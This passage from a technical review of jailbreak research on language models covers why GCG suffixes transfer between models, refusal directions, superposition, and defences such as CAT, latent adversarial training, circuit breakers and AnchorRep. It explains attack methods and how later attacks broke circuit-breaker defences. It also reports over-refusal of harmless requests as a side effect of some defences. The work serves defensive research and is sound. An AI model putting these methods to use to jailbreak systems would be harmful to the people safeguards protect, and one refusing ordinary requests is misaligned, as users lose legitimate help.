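A correlation between push and success doesn't prove that the push causes it. For example, a suffix that confuses the model might lower the refusal score and also make a harmful answer more likely for some other reason. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues therefore tried to change the measured quantities deliberately.

They first had Vicuna rephrase each request in ten ways and checked whether versions with a higher refusal score were harder to jailbreak. The correlation had the expected sign but was very weak, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. The change in score therefore explains less than 1% of the variation for Qwen and about 3% for Llama 3.2. Some rephrasings may have put the request in a hypothetical scenario, a common jailbreak technique, so the wording could have affected both the score and the outcome.

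The second experiment, run on Llama 3.2 with 20 requests, changed what GCG optimises. The objective still rewarded suffixes for making the target text more probable, but it also rewarded them for pushing the representation away from refusal or for moving it at right angles to the refusal direction.

| What the search also rewarded | Success without the reward | Success with the best of six strengths |
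|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 1.38% (552 of 40,000) | 2.14% (855 of 40,000) |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.45% (29 of 2,000) | 2.65% (53 of 2,000) |

Rewarding the push increased successes by about half, which is better evidence that the push causes success than the rephrasing experiment provides. When the reward was too strong, the success rate fell below its original level, probably because the search put too little weight on the target text.

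These gains are weak evidence about transfer, however. One pair in 20 combines a suffix with the request it was made for, so part of the improvement may come from better direct attacks. Picking the best of six strengths after seeing the results also makes the gains look larger. The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show that a stronger push on a source model helps a suffix work on other models.

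### Do similar models have the same weaknesses?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied many more models, but mostly with jailbreaks made without gradient-based optimisation. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. Most of the strategies use persuasion, role-play, special instructions or encoded text, but the set also includes ready-made GCG suffixes. They collected ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, about two million responses in total.

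The StrongREJECT judge scored each response from 0 to 1. The average of the ten scores is the jailbreak's strength, and the highest is its success. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 but the success is 0.9. For nearly a fifth of the prompts, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1, so collecting only one response per prompt can easily overstate or understate how well a jailbreak works.

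To compare models, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless instructions, so that the comparison wouldn't simply detect similar refusals. They recorded each model's hidden representation at the end of every instruction, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they then listed the 100 others whose representations were nearest. Two models are similar if their lists overlap:

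similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

With lists of only three neighbours, a question about thickening soup might have questions about stew, sauce and bread as its neighbours in one model, and questions about stew, sauce and poetry in another. Together the lists contain four different questions and share two of them, so the similarity is 0.5. With lists of 100, a similarity of 0.5 means that the models share about 67 neighbours on average (67/133 ≈ 0.5). Unrelated lists would share about one neighbour.

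This measure depends only on which instructions lie near each other, so it works for models with different embedding lengths, and rotating one model's coordinates doesn't change it. Two models could therefore have a perfect similarity of 1 even if a soft prompt made for one fails on the other.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether a prompt's strength on a source model predicted its success on a receiving model. They counted a prompt as successful if its highest score on the receiving model was at least 0.5. They measured prediction with AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful prompt was stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source model doesn't help predict success, and an AUROC of 1 means that it ranks every such pair correctly.

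Strength predicted transfer better when the models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similarity and AUROC were much more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

There are three reasons to treat this as a moderate result. The tighter relationship comes from only six large models, three of which are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The researchers also chose the depth at which they measured similarity because it predicted transfer best, which favours their hypothesis. Finally, AUROC measures how well strength ranks the prompts, not how many of them work. It could be 0.95 even if only 2% of prompts worked on the receiving model, provided those prompts were among the strongest on the source model.

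Model ability could also explain part of the relationship. A small model may fail to decode an encoded request and so score zero without refusing. Two models with similar abilities would succeed and fail on many of the same prompts, and they might also represent harmless instructions similarly.

Similarity is also the same in both directions, but jailbreaks often transfer better one way than the other, as they did between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Angell and colleagues averaged transfer in the two directions for each pair, which hides such differences. A fuller prediction would have to include how strongly the receiving model refuses, which would also help to explain why Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer to Llama 2 Chat.

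### What harmless answers give away

A correlation across 20 models can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues also changed how similar the models were. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained the source model further on the receiving model's answers to harmless requests, using none of its responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the models went from sharing about 44 of their 100 neighbours to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the source model also became more successful on the receiving model, both in the existing collection and among new suffixes optimised on the source model after its extra training.

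This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't isolate similarity as the cause. The extra training also changed which jailbreaks counted as strong on the source model, so the success rates before and after come from different sets of prompts. Transfer and similarity also didn't rise at the same pace. A useful control would be to train the source model on harmless answers from an unrelated model. If transfer to the original receiving model rose just as much, similarity between the source and receiving models couldn't be the reason.

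The main implication for defenders is that attackers can use a closed model's ordinary answers to build a better substitute for it. Refusing harmful requests or watching for people who send many of them doesn't prevent this. Models trained on another model's conversations may also unintentionally acquire some of that model's weaknesses, which would fit the suggestion that suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT.

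Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers that check a model's inputs or outputs, which developers can update without retraining the model. This is sensible because a suffix found on a substitute model would then also have to get past a classifier that the substitute doesn't imitate. They also claim that strengthening the safeguards in a model's weights can't fix the problem, but this goes beyond their evidence. They tested three pairs of models and didn't compare a receiving model before and after its refusals were strengthened.

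### One mechanism or several?

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found evidence that jailbreaks do not all work by lowering the score along one refusal direction, so a defender who monitors only that direction might miss some. They extended this evidence in a later version of the paper. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts. Since 35 × 300 is 10,500, the other 300 may be the unaltered requests.

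The researchers tried these prompts on five open models and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a prompt's hidden representations whether it would succeed. The probes used only the representation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two when their training examples included the same kinds of attack. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy usually fell below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing because the patterns they had learned to associate with success indicated failure for the new attack. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning,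 on which the probes did consistently better.

The researchers conclude that different families of attack rely on different mechanisms. Their experiment supports this but doesn't establish it, because a probe can score well just by recognising the type of attack. If role-play usually works on a model and encoded text usually fails, a probe that has learned to tell them apart will predict most outcomes correctly. It will then fail to predict outcomes for a third type, even if all three work in the same way. Ruling this out would require equal numbers of successes and failures within each type of attack.

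Some of the tests must also have been small, because the best attack on Llama 3.2 3B worked only 14% of the time (about 42 of 300 requests) and the median attack worked 2% of the time. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that a universal mechanism might exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

The probes were also used to change the models' hidden representations directly. Non-linear probes, which can recognise more complicated patterns than a single direction, raised and lowered harmful compliance more effectively than linear ones. This suggests that the patterns the probes found affect whether the models comply, and that a single direction misses part of those patterns.

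Ball and colleagues found more in common between jailbreaks. For each type of jailbreak, they computed a vector representing the typical change it makes to a model's hidden representations. Most pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, which is far higher than random directions would have, though a cosine of 0.5 still means an angle of 60 degrees. The vector from one type could also reduce the success of others, even when one type disguised the request in an unfamiliar format and the other set the model's instructions against its safety training.

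The two sets of results are compatible if jailbreaks share some effects and each family also has effects of its own. A vector that captures the shared effects could weaken many attacks, while a probe trained on the details of nine attacks could still misjudge a tenth. The findings on suffix push are also consistent with this, because they concern only GCG suffixes. They show that these suffixes often work by moving representations away from refusal, but not whether role-play or encoding attacks do the same.

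Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different sets of requests that a model should decline. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) studies models that reason in writing before they answer. Changing their hidden representations affected refusal less when the written reasoning stayed fixed than when the model could regenerate it. Reasoning that had already turned compliant also influenced the answer after the researchers stopped changing the representations. A suffix that moves such a model away from refusal at the end of the prompt may therefore fail if the model's later reasoning leads it back to refusing.

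### Superposition: more features than dimensions

None of this explains why separately trained models have similar weaknesses. One proposed explanation starts from the number of features a model has to represent, where a feature is a property of the input, such as being about soup. A model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden representation can represent at most 4,096 features using directions at right angles to one another. Models seem to store many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Most features are absent from any given text, so the overlaps usually do little harm.

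An attacker can make small overlaps between feature directions add up. Suppose the direction for "soup" overlaps slightly with those of 100 unrelated features, so that each adds 5% of its own strength to the soup reading. Activating one of them at a strength of 0.1 adds 0.005. Activating all 100 at that strength adds 0.5, although nothing in the input concerns soup. Ordinary text would almost never contain that combination, but an optimiser can search for it. This could explain why optimised inputs look like noise or gibberish.

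Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 with toy networks that had to store many features in a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature appeared, since networks pack rare features more densely. Vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen input changes rose with the number of features stored per dimension (a correlation of about 0.99).

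Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse by training toy networks to withstand such changes. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and the features interfered with each other about half as much. However, some networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody knows all the features it represents. They trained a second network to split its hidden representations into a small number of active features. The split worked better on robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary pictures did in the last stage of the network. Both results fit the theory, but neither experiment changed superposition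 in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness would change as a result.

### Why separately trained models might interfere in the same way

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, applied this account to transfer. Their explanation depends on the angles between features. Imagine three models that each store four features in two dimensions:

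| Model | Salt | Thunder | Soup | Dragon | Effect of adding "thunder" on the reading for "salt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| First, turned by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Different arrangement | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 |

In the first two models, the "salt" and "thunder" features point in opposite directions, so an attacker can suppress "salt" in either model by adding "thunder" to the input. In the third model, the features are at right angles, so adding "thunder" does not suppress "salt".

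Stevinson and colleagues proved this more generally for simple linear networks. If two networks' features differ only by a rotation, the best attack on the input is the same for both, because rotation doesn't change the angles between features. Attacks on the input can therefore transfer where attacks on the vectors fail, as in the earlier proof about two networks with identical outputs. Stevinson and colleagues also give a possible reason, missing from that proof, why separately trained networks might respond alike, which is that their training data encouraged similar angles.

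They tested this by training toy classifiers from different random starting points and varying which features tended to occur together. Features that often occur together interfere more often, so a network does better if their representations overlap less.

| Training data | Arrangement of the features | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Features occur independently | Differs from network to network | 5% |
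| Features occur in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Every feature tends to occur with its neighbours in a circle | Nearly the same | 98% |

This is a clear demonstration because the networks in each row learned from the same kind of data and differed only in their random start. Attacks transferred only when the data also favoured one arrangement of features over others. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, so that no overlap was necessary, the researchers found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts.

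They looked for signs of the same process in image classifiers. For example, when an attack made a network classify a truck as a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the angles between the classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the network had to represent the ten classes in two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. The two-dimensional network classified just 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the predictions were best for the least realistic network. Stronger regularisation, which also compressed the representations, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a forced bottleneck. The angles between classes were similar across networks with different random starts, but the transfer rates in the table come only from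 toy networks.

For language models, the theory predicts that text attacks transfer more often when the models' training text produces similar angles between their features, even if the models differ in size and coordinates. This fits the results of Angell and colleagues, whose similarity measure is also unaffected by rotation. But the theory can't easily explain why suffixes failed to transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which had much the same training, unless the features that control refusal are arranged differently in the two models.

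The theory also fits a suffix less naturally than a small change to a picture, because 20 extra tokens can change a hidden representation a great deal. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every attack depends on it. A researcher could also check this prediction in language with the transfer test proposed earlier for story models, by training some of the models on different stories and comparing the angles between their features.

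## Training models to withstand changes to their vectors

Gorton and Lewis made toy networks harder to fool with adversarial training, which meant training them on the small, deliberately chosen changes that had fooled them. It is one of the few defences that have held up well for image classifiers. In 2024, several teams adapted it to chat models, hoping that a model trained to withstand adversarial changes to its internal vectors would also withstand adversarial text.

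### A minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in T of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here x is a request, y is the answer the developer wants, δ is a change to the request, and T is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner search finds the change that raises the loss most. The outer search then adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that change, and the two steps repeat.

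Suppose a kitchen assistant has two possible sets of weights, and an attacker has two possible changes to a request for a peanut recipe. The numbers are losses, which are low when the assistant refuses.

| Weights | Unaltered request | First change | Second change | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training would choose A, and adversarial training would choose B.

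This training needs a lot of computation because of the inner search. If δ has to be text, a typical GCG search of 500 steps with 512 candidates each takes about 256,000 runs of the model to produce one suffix. R2D2, an earlier defence that trains against GCG suffixes, improves its suffixes for only five steps at a time to save time, but this still takes 2,565 runs and 5 gradient computations. When δ is a change to vectors, the gradient gives the next step directly, with no candidates to check. Ten steps take ten runs and ten gradient computations, or 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2.

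### Shifting the embeddings of a request

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this shortcut in a method called CAT. Unlike a soft prompt, which adds new vectors after the request, CAT's attack shifts the embedding of each token in the request. It can move each one only a limited distance, between about 5% and 30% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. The attack looks for the shift that makes a particular harmful answer most probable. The weights then change to reduce

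−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(normal answer | harmless request)

The last term keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. A second method, CAPO, drops that term and instead compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model.

Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed about 708 times as many passes as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO. Part of the difference arises because CAT and CAPO train for less time and on smaller batches, so the ratio of 128.5 for a single attack is a better measure of the computation saved by attacking vectors.

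Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. They also tested the models on 40 harmless requests phrased as commands and on MT-Bench, which scores answers to open-ended questions out of 10.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
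| Phi-3 Mini with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3 Mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |

(The paper's results table labels the defended Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and training settings describe CAT. The text also gives 40% for R2D2 under PAIR.)

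Training against vector shifts also protected models from text attacks, though unevenly. It worked well against GCG and AutoDAN, but PAIR, which rewrites the request in readable language, still broke Mistral in 77.5% of cases. The shifts seem to be responsible for the gains, because the same fine-tuning without them changed GCG's success by no more than one request in 40. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under vector attack and its loss under GCG. Their p-value (0.0075) is what such a correlation would have with only four models, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

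The training made the models substantially less useful, lowering MT-Bench scores by 0.6 to 1.8 points for the models in the table. R2D2 was also robust partly because it tended to refuse commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely, and polite phrasing could also get a harmful request past it. Standard knowledge tests didn't reveal this tendency because they don't use the chat format in which the model refuses.

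An attacker who knows about a defence can run a standard attack on the defended weights or design a new attack around the defence. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the first approach with GCG. They also ran the attack with hand-designed templates that had broken every undefended model it was tried on in the soft-prompt study, and its success rate on Phi-3 fell from 100% to zero. But they used its published commands and wrote no template for their defence. When they removed the limit on how far an attack could move the vectors, the attack broke every model.

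*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same reason for training on vectors: finding strong text attacks during training still takes too much computation.

### Changing hidden representations during training

Latent adversarial training is based on the idea that safety training may leave a model's older abilities largely intact under a thin layer of new behaviour. If so, changes deep inside the model might reactivate those abilities, giving training a chance to suppress them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) added vectors of limited length to the hidden representations at four layers, but only at the positions of the request. These vectors pushed the model towards a particular harmful answer, and the researchers trained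 it to refuse anyway.

They combined this with CAT-style changes to the embeddings and compared the result with refusal training alone, which rewards refusals and penalises harmful answers without changing any vectors. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With changes to vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
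| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The training again protected against text attacks too, but it lowered the knowledge test score by about 2.5 points. Refusal training alone achieved most of the reduction in success rates for GCG and prefilling. The Llama 3 comparison also didn't include a model trained with changes to the embeddings only, so we can't tell how much changing the hidden layers contributed. The true success rates may be lower, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes reported by their automated judge were mistakes.

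The method took nine times as many passes as refusal training. On Llama 2, R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as many.

The GCG and prefilling tests gave the attacker access to the defended model, but neither attack was redesigned to get past the defence. None of the jailbreak tests let an attacker optimise vectors freely. Sheshadri and colleagues also managed to jailbreak their Llama 3 model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

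### Circuit breakers redirect harmful representations

Andy Zou, who had led the 2023 research on GCG, took a different approach with another team. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models to lose the representations they need for a harmful answer, so the training involves no simulated attack. They gave a model examples of harmful answers and minimised

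max(0, cos(original representation, new representation))

Suppose the original representation of a peanut recipe is (3, 4). Leaving it unchanged gives a loss of 1, and moving it to (4, 3) gives 0.96. Moving it to (4, −3), at right angles to the original, reduces the loss to zero, and rotating it further does not reduce the loss any more. A second loss keeps the representations of harmless conversations close to their original values.

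A model that reliably refuses harmful requests rarely produces harmful answers to train it on, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from many of the training examples and kept only the answers. The model learns to break down once it has started a harmful answer, whatever the cause.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
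| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilled opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Soft prompt | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

R2D2 did best against GCG, the attack used in its training, and much worse against the other attacks. Circuit breakers protected against all of these attacks and barely lowered MT-Bench scores, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. In a version of Mistral that accepts images, circuit breakers also cut compliance with harmful requests by 84% under an optimised-image attack.

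Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the soft-prompt test on the same two models with a better optimiser and a more meaningful starting point. The attack's success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. When they counted an attack as successful if any of 20 responses to a request was harmful, as in the soft-prompt tests described earlier, both rates reached 100%. They also checked the judge's verdicts by hand. In a small random sample, it had counted one failure as a success, but three of 20 responses it had classed as harmless were harmful. They concluded that the judge probably hadn't overstated the success rate.

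The first improvement is more damaging because it doesn't depend on the number of responses, which shows that the original test used a weak attack. The 100% success rate is harder to interpret. The attack did equally well on models without circuit breakers, so the test can't show whether circuit breakers made the attack any harder. The result doesn't favour either defence over the other, since the models in the CAT paper, which Schwinn co-wrote, also failed against unlimited changes to vectors.

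It also doesn't invalidate the results for text. Schwinn and Geisler recommend soft prompts mainly as a check on surprisingly strong claims. They do mention that other testers were finding hand-made jailbreaks that worked on circuit-breaker models. Their own attack used knowledge of how the first evaluation had failed, but it didn't target the rerouted representations.

Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a small classifier to stop it when its representations looked harmful. With the better version of the classifier, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 6.8% of the time on average, fairly close to the 3.1% with circuit breakers. They point out that the attackers in this test didn't know about the classifier and so didn't try to fool it.

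### AnchorRep makes two models less alike

These defences were built to protect a model from attacks in general. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) designed one specifically against suffixes found on other models. Research on predicting transfer suggests that similar models share weaknesses, so making a model less similar to others might protect it.

AnchorRep compares the model to be defended with a second, unchanged model called the anchor. Its measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), depends on how each model arranges a set of requests relative to one another. For each model, one subtracts the average representation and then takes the dot product of every pair of requests. If K and M are the two resulting tables of dot products, then

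CKA = Σ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Mᵢⱼ²)

Here is a case with one number per representation and an average of zero:

| Model | Peanut soup | Peanut stew | Peanut brittle | Peanut fudge | CKA with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Before training | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After training | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Before training, both models separate requests about savoury dishes from requests about sweet ones, so their CKA is 1 even though the numbers in their vectors differ. After training, the defended model groups the requests in a way unrelated to the anchor's grouping.

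Repulsion alone stopped attacks but also ruined harmless answers. Wertheizer and colleagues therefore added losses that pull representations of harmful requests towards the refusal direction, keep other representations near their original positions, and preserve the model's output probabilities on harmless requests. They trained a small set of additional weights on 30 harmful requests, 500 harmless texts and 200 requests that only look harmful, without any attack strings. Training took 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics card.

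The evidence for the underlying idea is mixed. Among models of the same family, higher CKA correlated with more transfer (rank correlation 0.91, or 0.78 before the researchers excluded one model). Between families, the correlation was negative (−0.34), and three other measures of similarity showed the same reversal. This is a problem for the theory, because the defence is meant to stop transfer between families. The receiving model seems to matter more than its similarity to the source. Suffixes from any source almost never jailbroke Llama 3 or Phi-2, while between 60% and 82% of those from each source jailbroke NeuralChat.

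### Which models AnchorRep helped

For the cross-model test, Wertheizer and colleagues made GCG suffixes on 20 open models, including Llama 2, Gemma, Falcon and Zephyr, using about 100 harmful requests per model. They tested the suffixes on five receiving models before and after the defence training. About one suffix in 20 had been made on the receiving model itself. The researchers read the responses in both cases to correct the automated judge.

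| Receiving model | Anchor | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Qwen 1.5 7B | 36.02% | 1.14% |
| Vicuna 7B | Qwen 1.5 7B | 2.87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 Medium 14B | 1.49% | 0.43% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | Llama 3 8B | 1.34% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | Llama 3 8B | 1.14% | 0.95% |

AnchorRep reduces the success rate of cross-model attacks to about 1% or less on five models, but four of them were already below 3%, so only Mistral had much room to improve. Elsewhere the paper gives 1.1% for the defended Llama 3, so the smallest differences in the table deserve little weight. With HarmBench requests and suffixes from five source models, Mistral's rate fell from 11.8% to 2.0%, but Qwen's rose from 5.4% to 6.4%.

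Even Mistral's 36% may not be mostly due to transfer. Zou and colleagues found that this version of Mistral answered 57.8% of harmful requests with no attack at all. They used different requests and a different judge, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Mistral would probably have answered some of the 36% without a suffix. AnchorRep may therefore have worked largely by teaching a permissive model to refuse.

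An experiment on Mistral supports that interpretation. Wertheizer and colleagues varied the strength of the repulsion and kept the other losses unchanged. The refusals counted here are of harmless requests that look suspicious, taken from the OR-Bench benchmark.

| Strength of repulsion | Success of suffixes from other models | CKA with the anchor on harmful requests | Change in refusals | Change in MT-Bench |
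|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.58 | +32.4 points | −0.29 |
| 0.18 | 0% | 0.54 | +76.4 points | −1.42 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | 0.28 | +4.1 points | −0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.20 | +49.0 points | −2.34 |

Transfer disappeared even without repulsion, when the model was still twice as similar to the anchor as in the chosen version. Wertheizer and colleagues call repulsion the core security mechanism, but in this experiment its benefit was to limit unnecessary refusals. In preliminary runs with Vicuna, using an unchanged copy of Vicuna as the anchor worked about as well as using other models.

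The case for AnchorRep over other defences therefore depends on how useful it leaves the model. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained circuit breakers and two defences from 2025, RepBend and CRL, on Llama 3 and Mistral. All three also kept cross-model success below 2%. But the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 answered 77.1% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench with gibberish, and the CRL version of Mistral did so for 33.6%. RepBend raised the refusal rate by more than nine points on both models and turned 10% of Mistral's answers into gibberish. AnchorRep produced no gibberish, and it changed the refusal rate by between −7.7 and +6.2 points across the five models. On another benchmark of harmless requests, however, it raised Vicuna's refusal rate by 12.8 points.

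Circuit breakers make a model's representations useless when it starts to produce something harmful, so a false alarm produces gibberish. That would explain why the original researchers saw little damage on everyday requests. The comparison may also favour AnchorRep, whose settings were chosen using about 300 training runs, while the other defences used published recipes.

### One suffix on many requests

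Wertheizer and colleagues tested cross-prompt transfer separately, on Mistral alone. They took 15 suffixes, each made for one request, and added them to 29 other requests. The success rate was 51.3% on the undefended model and 1.8% on the defended one.

The suffixes came from five source models, so most of these trials also involved a change of model. Poorly optimised suffixes worked at least as well as well-optimised ones, and the subject of the original request made little difference. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the suffixes all exploit one shared direction that leads to compliance. A simpler explanation, which also applies to the cross-model figure, is that Mistral would have answered many of the requests anyway. Sending it the 29 requests without a suffix would help settle this.

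### Attacks on the defended weights

Wertheizer and colleagues also ran five attacks directly on each defended model, with 100 requests per attack. The table gives the change in each attack's success rate from the undefended model, in percentage points. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite the request.

| Defended model | GCG | Changes to embeddings | PAIR | AutoDAN | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
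| Mistral 7B | −36 | −42 | −10 | −74 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | −32 | −6 | −14 | −38 | −14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | −28 | −50 | −4 | −8 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | −12 | −8 | −10 | −12 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −32 | −4 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

These results are better evidence for the defence than the transfer test, because the attacks succeeded more often on the undefended models. GCG suffixes from other models hardly ever worked on Qwen, but a direct GCG attack must have succeeded at least 32% of the time for its rate to fall by 32 points. Protection against changes to the embeddings was much weaker on the largest models, where these attacks still succeeded on 40% to 88% of requests. TAP still succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 3.

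All five attacks kept their usual objectives. An attacker who knew about AnchorRep could also reward inputs that move the representations back to where the undefended model would have put them. Wertheizer and colleagues acknowledge that someone with both the defended model and its anchor might get round the repulsion. They trained two versions of Llama 3 against two anchors at once to make this harder, and suffixes from the original test succeeded on 0.6% and 0.1% of requests. They left for future work the testing of an attack optimised against the defended model and its anchors together.
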